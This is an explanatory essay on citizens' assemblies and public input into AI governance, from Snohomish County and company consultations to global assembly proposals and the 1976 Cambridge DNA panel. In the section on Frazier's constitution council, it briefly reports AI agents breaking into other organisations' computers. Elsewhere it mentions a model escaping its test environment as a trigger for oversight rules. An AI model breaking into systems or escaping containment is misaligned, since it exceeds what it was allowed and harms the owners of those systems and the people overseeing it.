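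1. The county council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to use an assembly, as HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026) recounts. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, from a German group that promotes such assemblies, the council also agreed in advance to receive the recommendations officially and respond to them.
2. The organizers, from the nonprofit National Civic League, mailed 15,000 invitations. They delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organizations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address.
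3. From the people who replied, they picked a group that matched the county on characteristics such as age, gender and place of residence. They paid each member $500 and provided childcare.
4. Members heard from and questioned computer scientists, a law professor, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway.
5. Facilitators led small-group discussions and role-playing exercises. In one, a 911 caller dealing with a heart attack had to get past an obtuse AI operator.
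6. Members voted anonymously on their phones. A recommendation needed 80 percent support to pass.

Thirty-five recommendations passed. Members wanted the county to disclose when employees use AI to answer emails, leave final decisions to people, and set up an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county staff.

Accounts differ on how many people took part. KNKX reported 29 members, while the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* give 40. The voting figures fit 29 better, at least for the final weekend. A recommendation that the county shouldn't use AI to replace whole departments failed with 79 percent support, which matches 23 votes out of 29 but no possible count out of 40. If all 29 voted, the recommendation fell one vote short.

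Some members thought the scope was too narrow. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, wanted more time on the environmental effects of data centers, but the facilitators kept steering the group back to what the county controls. She and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations, which the facilitators agreed to include as an appendix. No county employees spoke to the assembly, because the county executive wanted to protect its independence, so members wrote rules for employees they had not been able to question.

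### How it differs from a poll or an open consultation

A poll measures what people think now, even if they have only just considered the question. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026), an interview with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, describes polls in its introduction as only broad indicators of how the public would judge particular proposals. Citizens' assemblies give a group of people time to learn about an issue and debate it before they report their views.

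An assembly is a poor substitute for a poll. Even a perfectly random sample of 29 people has a margin of error of about 18 points, compared with 3 for a sample of a thousand, so an 80 percent vote in the assembly doesn't mean 80 percent of the county agrees. The recommendations and the reasons behind them are more useful than the percentages.

People with the most time or the strongest feelings tend to dominate open consultations. Mackey Guenther, one of the Snohomish facilitators, used to collect public feedback for a nearby city. He found that older, retired homeowners were often overrepresented and young working families were missing.

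A lottery reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because people can decline the invitation. In the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, organizers invited 5,000 residents to an assembly in 2026, and 376 applied, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*. The organizers could balance the final 78 members for age and education, but not for whatever led those 376 people to apply. Volunteer polling panels have the same weakness.

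### Exercises run by AI companies

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a chatbot's constitution, a document that sets out the values a company trains its models to follow. Participants used an online tool called Polis to propose short statements and vote on each other's. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into principles and trained a small model on them. The participants never met, so the exercise was more like an interactive survey than an assembly.

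About half of the public's principles overlapped with the ones Anthropic had written itself. The public's version put more stress on being impartial and on serving people with disabilities. Anthropic found that a model trained on the public's principles was less biased in some areas than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed about as well on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

The exercise didn't bind Anthropic to anything. In 2024 the company added one of the public's principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models. But in January 2026 it published a new constitution, written by a small internal team with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. In her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Hélène Landemore, a Yale political theorist who designs citizens' assemblies, urges the company to open the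 next revision to the public.

Anthropic has since consulted far more people, using an AI interviewer in 2025 to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped it would do for them. Because these were all customers, the interviews left out people who avoid AI, who may have the strongest objections to it.

In 2023, OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to develop ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised the program, says it never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang described a separate survey of about a thousand Americans that OpenAI ran with the Collective Intelligence Project. Her main conclusion was that people wanted OpenAI to be more accountable and didn't want it to adjust everyone's chatbot in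 private.

In August 2025 OpenAI used a public survey to revise the document that sets out how its models should behave. It compared the answers of about 1,000 people in various countries with its existing rules and changed some of the rules where the two disagreed. OpenAI chose the questions and decided which disagreements to act on, so the public could influence the rules but could not require changes.

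Meta came closest to running real deliberations. In 2022, it and Stanford University brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online discussions about harassment in virtual reality. Meta held two more forums in 2023 and 2024, each with over 1,000 participants, on topics such as how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep their data. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Kris Rose (2026) writes that this work has grown into a consortium of several companies. Rose, who held a policy job at Meta at the time, also acknowledges that many early attempts at public input on AI were seen as "nice to have", which made them easy to keep apart from the decisions that mattered.

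All these exercises dealt with how AI products should behave. None of the companies asked the public how fast to build the next model or whether to build it, the decisions on which their interests are most likely to conflict with the public's.

### Assemblies held by governments and universities

Public bodies have asked similarly narrow questions. The table also includes an Irish jury, described in The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025), and a Swiss assembly, described in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*.

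| Place and date | Members | Organizer | Subject | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, September–December 2024 | 24 | A platform of patient groups, scientists and industry | AI in healthcare | 25 recommendations, including strong laws and regulation |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | A university's AI center | How to govern AI | 20 proposals on privacy, transparency and human control |
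| Snohomish County, spring 2026 | 29 | The county council and a nonprofit | AI in county government | 35 recommendations, including an oversight board |
| North Rhine-Westphalia, April–June 2026 | 78 | The state parliament | Digital technology and AI in old age | A chatbot for questions about care, and more robots in nursing homes |

The German members were much keener on AI than the ones in Snohomish. This may reflect a real difference in opinion, but the German organizers also asked how digital progress and AI could support independent living in old age, which assumes that AI can help. The same 78 people might have answered differently if asked whether nursing homes should use robots at all.

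The official responses have been polite so far. The president of North Rhine-Westphalia's parliament accepted the report and called it a valuable contribution. Its members were to debate the report and then send it to a committee. Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*, reported the county's reaction in July. Recognizing the assembly's work doesn't commit the council to adopting its recommendations. Before the final report arrived, councilmembers had promised only to consider putting them into law. The Irish and Swiss organizers had no legislature behind them, so they couldn't promise that lawmakers would consider the recommendations.

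Others want national assemblies to consider broader questions. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that an Irish parliamentary committee recommended one as one of 85 recommendations. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent British assembly on AI and society. Unlike a one-off assembly, which disbands after delivering its report, a permanent one could return to the subject as the technology changes.

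#### Attempts to go global

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The panel assesses the evidence, and governments meet in the Dialogue to discuss what to do about it. The panel's 40 researchers released their first assessment on July 1, 2026, a week before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva (Finlay, 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*).

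Neither body has members chosen by lottery. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with about 30 supporting organizations, wants to attach public deliberation to the Dialogue. It published a white paper and held events in Geneva in July. According to the summary on the Social Science Research Council's page *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, AI governance will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash without such deliberation. At the end of July the campaign sent recommendations for the next Dialogue, which suggests that the first hadn't given the campaign what it wanted. By September it was designing a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies.

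Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) already listed the idea of linking many local discussions among several options, along with a fund that would pay existing assemblies to take up AI. Local meetings are cheaper than flying people to Geneva, but somebody still has to combine hundreds of reports into one, and whoever does this has a lot of influence over the result.

A Global Citizens' Assembly also exists, at least as an organization. In March 2025, *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reported that its founders were still setting it up and planned to start with climate change.

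### Whether deliberation changes people's minds

Some of the Snohomish members said it had. Hillary Moralez arrived hoping to stop the county's use of AI entirely and came to see its value for services such as translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who wanted a more efficient county government, said he now thought more about fairness and social effects. They were talking to a reporter at the end of three friendly weekends, when people tend to be generous about the experience, though they may well be right about themselves.

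A proper test compares members' views before and after with those of similar people who didn't take part. The political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues did this in 2019 with about 500 American voters, who spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care and other political issues. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most, while a control group changed much less. This is good evidence that structured discussion can change minds. But those issues were familiar, and many people know little about AI, so the briefing and the choice of speakers could have a bigger effect on them.

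One way to test the speakers' influence would be to run two assemblies on the same question with briefings from different teams. If both groups reached similar conclusions, those conclusions probably came from the members' own judgment, but if they didn't, the speakers may have decided the outcome.

The evidence that public input builds trust in government is weaker than its supporters suggest. Rose cites Tang's finding that trust in Taiwan rose from 9 percent in 2014 to 70 percent in 2020, after the government adopted new digital tools for consultation. But either the change of ruling party in 2016 or Taiwan's unusual success against Covid-19 by 2020 could account for much of the rise.

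When an assembly succeeds in informing its members, they also become less like the rest of the public. Someone who reads that 29 strangers approved an AI oversight board hasn't heard the evidence that persuaded them, and may trust the result no more than if a committee of officials had produced it.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026, eleven days after Dario Amodei called for slower development, Landemore and Tang proposed a citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026) starts from the fact that several chief executives had agreed the race was too fast, but none could safely leave it. American companies and officials say China will win if they slow down, and China's government has the same fear about the United States.

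Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then those who stay get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only out of fear that somebody else will.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a company, racing is worth 4, and slowing down while a rival races is worth nothing. The company should slow down if:

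chance that every rival slows down × 10 > 4

Slowing down is the better choice for a company only if it is more than 40 percent sure that all its rivals will hold back too. If it has four rivals and thinks each is 80 percent likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, which is barely enough. At 95 percent each, the chance is 81 percent, and slowing down is clearly better. A small increase in trust can therefore end the race without anyone forcing the companies to stop.

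Landemore and Tang think this trust requires verification and a witness all sides believe. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could provide some verification. But the companies engage those evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival government has little reason to accept the results. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

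The argument depends on whether the race is a stag hunt. Suppose instead that racing is worth 12 to a company whose rivals all slow down, and still only 4 if they race too. Each company should then race whatever it expects the others to do, even though a shared slowdown would be worth 10 to each of them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a trusted witness can't solve it, because a company that was certain its rivals would slow down would still want to race. A government that expects the first superintelligence to give it lasting military dominance may see the race this way. Landemore and Tang's account fits leaders who fear the technology more than they want the lead, and it isn't clear that Trump or Xi is one of them.

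An assembly of ordinary people couldn't inspect a training run, so it would have to rely on technical evaluators, though it could decide which evaluators to trust and how much risk is acceptable. Assemblies would find it especially hard to stay independent of the government in China, where organizers would probably need official permission to choose members by lottery and members might be afraid to contradict the authorities.

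#### Convening it and keeping up

Landemore has wanted something like this for years. Landemore (2023) was already calling for a global, democratic approach to governing AI that would go beyond new government agencies. Her August 2026 essay sets out a plan with three tiers:

1. Within months, the leading chatbots ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models combine the answers into a draft constitution, which could show where regions disagree.
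2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators, and revise it.
3. Over several years, countries hold local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums. A final global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the text.

The UN would be the natural convener of the final assembly, but AI companies would convene the first tier because their chatbots already reach about a billion people a month, which no government or broadcaster can match. The companies would therefore ask the first question, and their products would summarize the answers. Landemore acknowledges the danger, citing an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's, and some were more secular or individualist than those of any society. She proposes using several models,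 so that their disagreements are recorded, and then having people correct the draft, but the models would still belong to a few companies with similar interests.

The resulting constitution would have moral but not legal force, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Landemore suggests that countries and companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to favorable deals on chips. But only governments and companies can impose those penalties, so the assembly would depend on the institutions it was trying to restrain.

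The plan's other weakness is speed. The first tier could be ready within months, but it is the least representative of the three. The most legitimate part would take years, while AI companies make training and release decisions every few weeks. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post from August 2026, suggests a partial solution in which an assembly sets limits before an emergency, officials act quickly within them, and the assembly later judges whether they acted legitimately. For example, an assembly could decide in advance that any model that escapes its test environment stays off the market until outsiders have investigated.

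### A council to choose AI constitutions

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposes a more modest plan in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026). A council of 100 Americans, chosen at random for two-year terms, would spend three months learning about AI and then select three constitutions from a pool. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models to follow one of the three.

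AI companies, nonprofits and university programs could submit constitutions, and so could members of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that tests AI models, would check that each submission was complete and didn't create undue risks. It would also monitor how models behaved under the chosen constitutions. The choices would stand for two years, but CAISI could call the council back if advances in AI made a chosen constitution inadequate.

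A group of 100 is large enough to include most minority opinions. If 5 percent of Americans hold a view, the chance that a random group of 100 includes nobody who shares it is less than 1 percent. For a group the size of Snohomish's, the chance is about 23 percent.

The council would have limited control because it would choose among constitutions that others had written. Companies have the most experience in writing constitutions and could all submit their own. Since a company needs only one acceptable constitution out of three, the council might approve roughly what the three biggest companies already do. Government and industry experts would also write the training materials, and CAISI would decide when the council should meet early. An administration that disliked the council could influence it through CAISI without interfering with the lottery.

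Unlike Landemore's plan, Frazier's would put pressure on companies. None would have to comply, but Frazier expects few to give up federal contracts, and he thinks private customers would come to prefer models that meet the same standard. But the government would first have to adopt the rule, and a company could train one model for federal agencies and another for everyone else.

A constitution also matters only if the model follows it. Frazier called constitutions "very effective" in June 2026. The next month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. A constitution telling those models not to break into other people's computers might not have stopped them.

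The council could probably keep up with changes in public values, which tend to be slow, but it would have more trouble keeping up with new capabilities. A council that made its choices in July 2024 wouldn't have been due to revisit them until July 2026, the month of the break-in. The council would also have no control over the pace of development, because a company could follow an approved constitution and still build superintelligence as fast as it liked.

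### Consultation without power

Moralez was frustrated to learn how much AI Snohomish County already used, including license plate cameras, Microsoft's Copilot and a system that suggests questions for 911 operators to ask. Officials had chosen these tools without consulting residents, and another participant asked why the group was there. When an assembly meets after the main decisions have been made, officials can cite it as proof of public support for them, even though residents had no say.

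People who study citizen participation know well that it can be disconnected from decision-making. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) lists this among the persistent obstacles. Two contributors to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, drawing on experience in the Obama administration and Singapore, warn that online platforms can attract many participants without giving them real influence. Two others criticize the use of AI to simulate citizens' opinions, which would remove citizens from the process.

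Supporters sometimes describe the benefits in ways that encourage this suspicion. Rose writes that public input will ease anxiety about AI and increase its adoption, and Frazier wants to prevent a mass movement against it. Both also want the public to have real influence. But a company that cared only about calming people could count a consultation that changed nothing as a success.

Assemblies shouldn't have the final word, because nobody elected the 29 people in Snohomish and voters can't remove them if their rules turn out badly. A duty to respond is a reasonable compromise, since the council keeps its authority but has to explain why when it rejects a recommendation.

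Two European assemblies on other subjects show how much the sponsor's commitment matters. Ireland's citizens' assembly recommended legalizing abortion in 2017, and the government put the question to a referendum, which passed the next year with 66 percent of the vote. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. The members met again in 2021 and graded the government's response at an average of about 3 out of 10.

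AI companies have not made even the promise that Macron made. A company could commit in advance to either adopt any principle that 80 percent of an assembly supports or publish its reasons for refusing. It would give up little if the commitment covered only chatbot manners. A commitment that covered when to train or release the next model would be much more valuable, but much harder to get.

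## Who ought to have a say in how AI is developed

Some people think the public has a right to share in decisions about how fast to build AI. Others think public involvement would lead to better decisions. The second claim fails if the public would make those decisions worse, but the first doesn't, just as people's right to vote doesn't depend on voting wisely.

Disputes about AI also tend to mix facts with values. Suppose that a company should build a system only if:

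estimated chance of catastrophe < highest chance worth accepting

Specialists should usually be better than other people at estimating the chance of catastrophe, which is a question of fact. But how high a chance is worth accepting is a question of value, and an engineer's answer to it counts for no more than a nurse's. Two people can agree that the chance is 1 percent and still disagree about going ahead, perhaps because one of them has a disease that AI might cure, and more data wouldn't settle their disagreement.

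### Arguments for a public say

#### Everyone affected should take part

The all-affected principle gives the most direct argument:

1. People should have a say in decisions that affect their interests.
2. A decision to build superintelligence would affect everyone's interests.
3. Therefore, everyone should have a say in it.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the principle of giving a say to everyone a decision affects is more demanding than it looks, because we often can't tell whom a decision will affect until somebody has made it. A translator in Nairobi may lose her clients if OpenAI releases a model, but not if OpenAI shelves it. It makes no sense to give her a vote only if the release goes ahead. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which for most big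 decisions means nearly everyone on Earth.

Critics object that giving a say to everyone affected by a decision would give Brazilians a vote on American interest rates. The principle seems less absurd for superintelligence, which could kill people in any country. Americans are only about 4 percent of the world's population, so even a national referendum in the United States would leave out nearly everyone with a stake in the result.

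The principle also doesn't settle whether votes should be equal. Angell and Huseby consider in *The All Affected Principle* whether people with more at stake should have more voting weight. A data center matters much more to the family next door than to someone in another state. Extinction would kill everyone, which is a fairly good reason for equal votes on that risk.

#### Serious risks require consent

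Another argument is that nobody may expose others to a serious risk of death without their consent. If building superintelligence creates such a risk, companies need the consent of everyone alive. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent, but a far smaller chance would also be serious, because even a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

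Requiring approval of serious risks through a fair public procedure is more defensible than requiring consent from everyone exposed to them. Requiring everyone's consent would rule out driving, which puts pedestrians at some risk, and would let one person stop any risky project. In practice, people consent to such risks collectively, through legislatures that set speed limits and safety standards.

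The argument also treats not building as the safe choice. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has suggested that AI could help bring child mortality close to zero and speed up cancer treatment, according to Hindustan Times' *‘History will be stunned’*. If he is right, people would also die because of a delay, and they haven't consented to it. Supporters of a pause can answer that companies can resume work after a delay, while nobody can undo extinction. This is a good defense of a pause of a year or two, although it is no comfort to the people who die in the meantime. It is a much weaker defense of a permanent ban.

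#### Companies in a race are poor judges of its pace

We don't normally let people judge a case in which they have a large stake, and AI companies have billions of dollars that depend on the pace of development. In Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), Gates said of the industry's leaders, "I don't really know anybody who's not concerned." If they are concerned but keep building at full speed, competition may be influencing the pace more than their own judgment of the danger does.

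Having several companies makes this worse, even if each is honest. Suppose that five companies independently assess a dangerous design, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. Any of them can build it without the others' agreement:

chance that at least one builds it = 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 percent

Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If all five companies relied on the same evidence and made the same mistakes, the figure would fall toward 10 percent, but the most optimistic one would still decide for everyone.

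This is a strong argument for outside limits, but it doesn't show that the public should set them. A government that believes it is racing China also has a conflict of interest.

#### Outsiders may catch errors that experts share

People with the same training often make the same assumptions, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, British government scientists expected radioactive contamination in the sheep of Cumbria, in northwest England, to fade within weeks. They based this on how cesium behaves in clay, but the soil on the Cumbrian hills is largely peat, and restrictions on some farms lasted more than 20 years. The official advice had also ignored things local farmers knew about how sheep graze.

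In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans re-examine the sheep farmers' case and separate expertise from political rights. They argue that the farmers deserved a hearing because they knew about sheep, whether or not they had a right to vote on the matter. They conclude that technical decisions sometimes need more public involvement and sometimes less. For AI, this supports listening to teachers about chatbots in schools and to nurses about chatbots in hospitals. It gives less support to asking either group whether a training run is safe.

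### The Cambridge panel, 1976–1977

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, once asked a panel of residents to review recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some scientists feared that an altered microbe might escape from a laboratory and start an epidemic. At a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, molecular biologists roughly agreed on precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4.

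A newspaper helped turn Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory into a public issue. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts that one of Mayor Alfred Vellucci's secretaries noticed a Boston Phoenix cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard". Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard, convened hearings. In July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

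#### The members and their work

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members. He told the council in a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976) that he had rejected two other designs. He expected that if he mixed supporters, opponents and neutral residents, the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals, and he thought it would be hard to find biologists who hadn't already made up their minds. He therefore asked residents from different backgrounds to serve.

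The eight voting members were:

- a businessman who had been mayor
- a former city councilor
- a structural engineer
- a doctor who specialized in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse and social worker
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board
- a member of a neighborhood citizens' committee
- Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist at Tufts University

The city's health commissioner was the original chair but gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, which may be why the group is sometimes described as having nine members. Nobody in the group worked with recombinant DNA, but it was lay only in a loose sense, because several members had medical or technical training and two had held elected office.

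The board met for more than four months and heard 75 hours of testimony from NIH officials, prominent supporters of the research, laboratory technicians and opponents. Those figures come from *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), an article in the magazine of Science for the People, a left-wing group critical of the research. The board could also hire consultants and ask the universities for their laboratory plans. Scheffler writes that the board acted as a citizens' court and wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt that the research was safe for the city.

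#### The recommendation

Sidney Udenfriend, an NIH adviser, had warned of "brush fires" if communities helped decide what was hazardous. But in January 1977 the board recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines and some extra rules. Dalton wrote in *DNA, Eventually*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, that the most important extra rule was probably a requirement to use bacteria that rarely survive outside a laboratory. The board also wanted health monitoring and a permanent city committee to oversee the work.

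George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board. Meselson's only reservation was that the board's rules for P3 work would be strict enough for P4. The council adopted the recommendations in February and banned P4 research.

People disagreed about how much the city's standards hindered research. Time's *Doomsday* described them as only slightly stricter than the NIH's. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning virologist at MIT, complained that the city had forbidden experiments that the NIH allowed. Walter Gilbert of Harvard, fearing delays, took some of his gene-cloning work to a British biological warfare laboratory.

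#### What happened afterwards

The city's oversight soon broke down. By 1979 the permanent committee had lost too many members to enforce anything, and a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the rules. The mistake came to light when Biogen, a new biotechnology company, wrote to ask about opening a laboratory.

The original board reconvened in 1980 to consider Biogen's plans. It found that many buildings near the site had wooden sewer pipes more than 100 years old, which were notorious for leaking into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilize its waste before putting it down the drain. This shows how a local inquiry can find a hazard that biologists at a conference in California would probably have missed.

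Biogen came to prefer Cambridge's strict rules on recombinant DNA to the uncertainty in neighboring cities. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville, which had no rules, and gave up on its site there after 200 residents came to a meeting and officials refused a permit. The Boston area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, and 90 of its communities had recombinant DNA rules by 2024. The rules didn't prevent this growth, though they may not have caused it, because Biogen also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT.

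#### How far the analogy goes

Krimsky rightly saw the board as a counterexample to doubts that citizens could understand a complex technical debate, but it is a single case from a city full of scientists. Even Park and Thacher, who admired the board, thought cities couldn't count on the same selection procedure to work routinely.

The board also had an easier job than a panel on superintelligence would. Sullivan had asked it about public health risks in one city, and it explicitly set aside the larger philosophical issues. Its members could question dissenting scientists who understood the experiments, while much of the evidence about frontier AI is inside the companies. Cambridge could also stop the experiments within the city, where residents feared the consequences, but a city that banned AI training would still be exposed to a system trained elsewhere.

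The worst fears about recombinant DNA never came true. The case therefore shows that residents can approve a useful technology without panicking, but not whether they would recognize one that was too dangerous.

### Arguments for limiting the public's role

The most common objection to giving the public a say is that AI is too technical. Park and Thacher answered this kind of objection in 1977: top government leaders don't understand the science either and have to choose which experts to believe. Citizens can do the same by asking what an expert stands to gain. James O'Sullivan adds in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that people don't need to understand backpropagation, the method used to adjust a model's weights during training, to debate whether the police should use software to predict crime.

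O'Sullivan's reply works well for predictive policing, since people can see what it does and judge whether they want it. It works less well for superintelligence, because a sensible person's answer depends heavily on whether the chance of disaster is 0.1 percent or 10 percent, and experts disagree by at least that much. But this uncertainty also raises the question of who has to prove their case, which is a question of values that technical training can't settle. The Cambridge board wanted the scientists to prove that their research was safe, while someone else might let work go ahead until its critics prove that it is dangerous.

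A related worry is that companies and campaigners can manipulate public opinion, as they try to do with paid videos about China and extinction. But lobbyists also work on legislators and presidents, so excluding the public wouldn't prevent manipulation. A panel that hears both sides for 75 hours should be harder to mislead than someone who sees one video. Whoever picks the witnesses can still steer the panel, which is a reason to let both sides call their own.

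Democracy is also slow. The Cambridge board took five months to report on one kind of laboratory, and AI companies may release several models in that time. One proposal for citizens' assemblies would set limits in advance, which can shorten the wait. The remaining delay mostly postpones benefits if every company has to wait, but it may increase the danger if one company waits while a less careful one carries on.

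Some information has to stay secret because publishing it would help criminals, such as exactly how a model breaks into computers or how a company guards its weights. But the public can decide how much risk to accept without seeing these details, and a small group can examine secret evidence for everyone else, as juries and legislative committees sometimes do. The rest of the public would have to trust that group, and a company could use "security" as an excuse to hide an embarrassing test result, so an independent body should decide what stays secret.

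#### Whether restraint hands the lead to China

President Trump has argued that excessive regulation could let China overtake the United States. *AI could cause a billion deaths, safety concerns 'not a hoax'* (Rai, 2026) reports Gates's reply that required safeguards would add some costs but would not dramatically slow the industry. Gates also thinks China would want to prevent attacks that use AI, whatever America does.

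The objection that restraint would give up the American lead over China is weak against testing and audits, but strong against a long pause that only one country observes. Suppose the lead is 6 to 12 months, which is about the most Dario Amodei thinks it usually is. If Chinese companies kept going at the same speed, a month-long safety test would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of that lead. A two-year pause by the United States alone would use up all of it.

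It also assumes that losing the lead is worse than the danger that restraint would reduce. Someone who thinks a hurried American superintelligence would probably kill everyone has no reason to want America to build it first, while someone who thinks that risk is tiny and fears Chinese dominance will reasonably want to keep racing. They disagree about facts, so more evidence could bring them closer, but a vote would only show which view is more popular.

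### The positions in the current dispute

#### Company leaders who want governments to set the pace

Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have both said that the industry needs to pace itself, and both companies want national rules. Their best argument is that no company can safely slow down alone, so only a government can make all of them slow down together. The request is sincere if they would accept rules that hurt their own business. There is reason to doubt this, because OpenAI's president is one of the biggest donors to a super PAC that wants light regulation.

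Companies that ask for rules also tend to help write them. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* calls the Asilomar conference a poor model for governing gene editing. Scientists at Asilomar discussed how to do the research safely, and by then hardly questioned whether to do it. Amodei's proposals for outside evaluators and a coordinated pace are open to a similar objection because they assume that companies will keep building.

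#### The White House and self-policing

Trump prefers to let the companies police themselves, under a voluntary accord and oversight by a strong president. The best argument for this is the democratic one that Americans elected him and can replace his party, while nobody elected Altman. Another argument is that officials who understand the technology less well than the companies do could write bad rules.

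Bill Gates told NPR's *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* (2026) that federal officials are having to catch up on AI, as they never did with rockets or nuclear weapons, because government research didn't produce modern AI. He wants the government to acquire the expertise it lacks. A president who relies on voluntary promises also leaves most decisions to the companies, so voters gain little control over those decisions by electing him.

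#### Gates and a public democratic process

Bill Gates wrote in an August 2026 essay that AI companies shouldn't "lead the charge" in planning for the technology, Gizmodo reported. He wanted a "public democratic process" that included teachers, health workers and community leaders as well as politicians and officials. He also called for national bodies, and for a global one because some risks cross borders, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body to manage ‘turbulent’ AI*. Axios reported that he would also consider reserving some jobs for humans and taxing the use of AI.

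Gates criticized the executives more directly in an interview with The Economist, saying that history would be "stunned" by how much power Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had, and that individual companies could no longer moderate the technology. Business Today's *Bill Gates warns Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei have too* reports that he also sees a need for strategic alignment with China.

Gates's process would include far more people than now make decisions about AI, but most of those he lists already have some professional or political standing, so it might have left out the people in Cambridge who lived above the leaking pipes. He said he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide but didn't expect one, so his process would mainly help society adapt to a pace others set.

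Gates is an unusual critic of concentrated power because he has had a lot of it himself. He left Microsoft's board in 2020 and says the profits from his active technology investments go to his foundation. The foundation also helps fund NPR, which disclosed this at the start of its interview.

#### The claim that superintelligence talk serves company power

O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork in Ireland, thinks that much of the talk about superintelligence helps the companies. His argument runs roughly as follows:

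1. Company leaders say that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does and could destroy humanity.
2. People who believe this conclude that somebody responsible must build it first and that there is no time for public debate.
3. The talk therefore leaves company leaders with more money and power, and less oversight.

He cites OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 as evidence of who really holds power. The board dismissed Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. The episode is good evidence that a company's own board may be unable to restrain it, but weaker evidence about superintelligence talk, because employees with very valuable shares had a financial reason to want Altman back.

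His evidence on regulation partly undermines his argument. He complains that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put its strongest obligations on the makers of very large models, when workplace surveillance and biased software were already harming people. But the order reduced those companies' freedom by making them share technical information with the government. Amazon's warehouse workers gained nothing when Trump revoked it in January 2025. The largest experiment on the related claim that talk of extinction distracts readers from present harms gave it little support.

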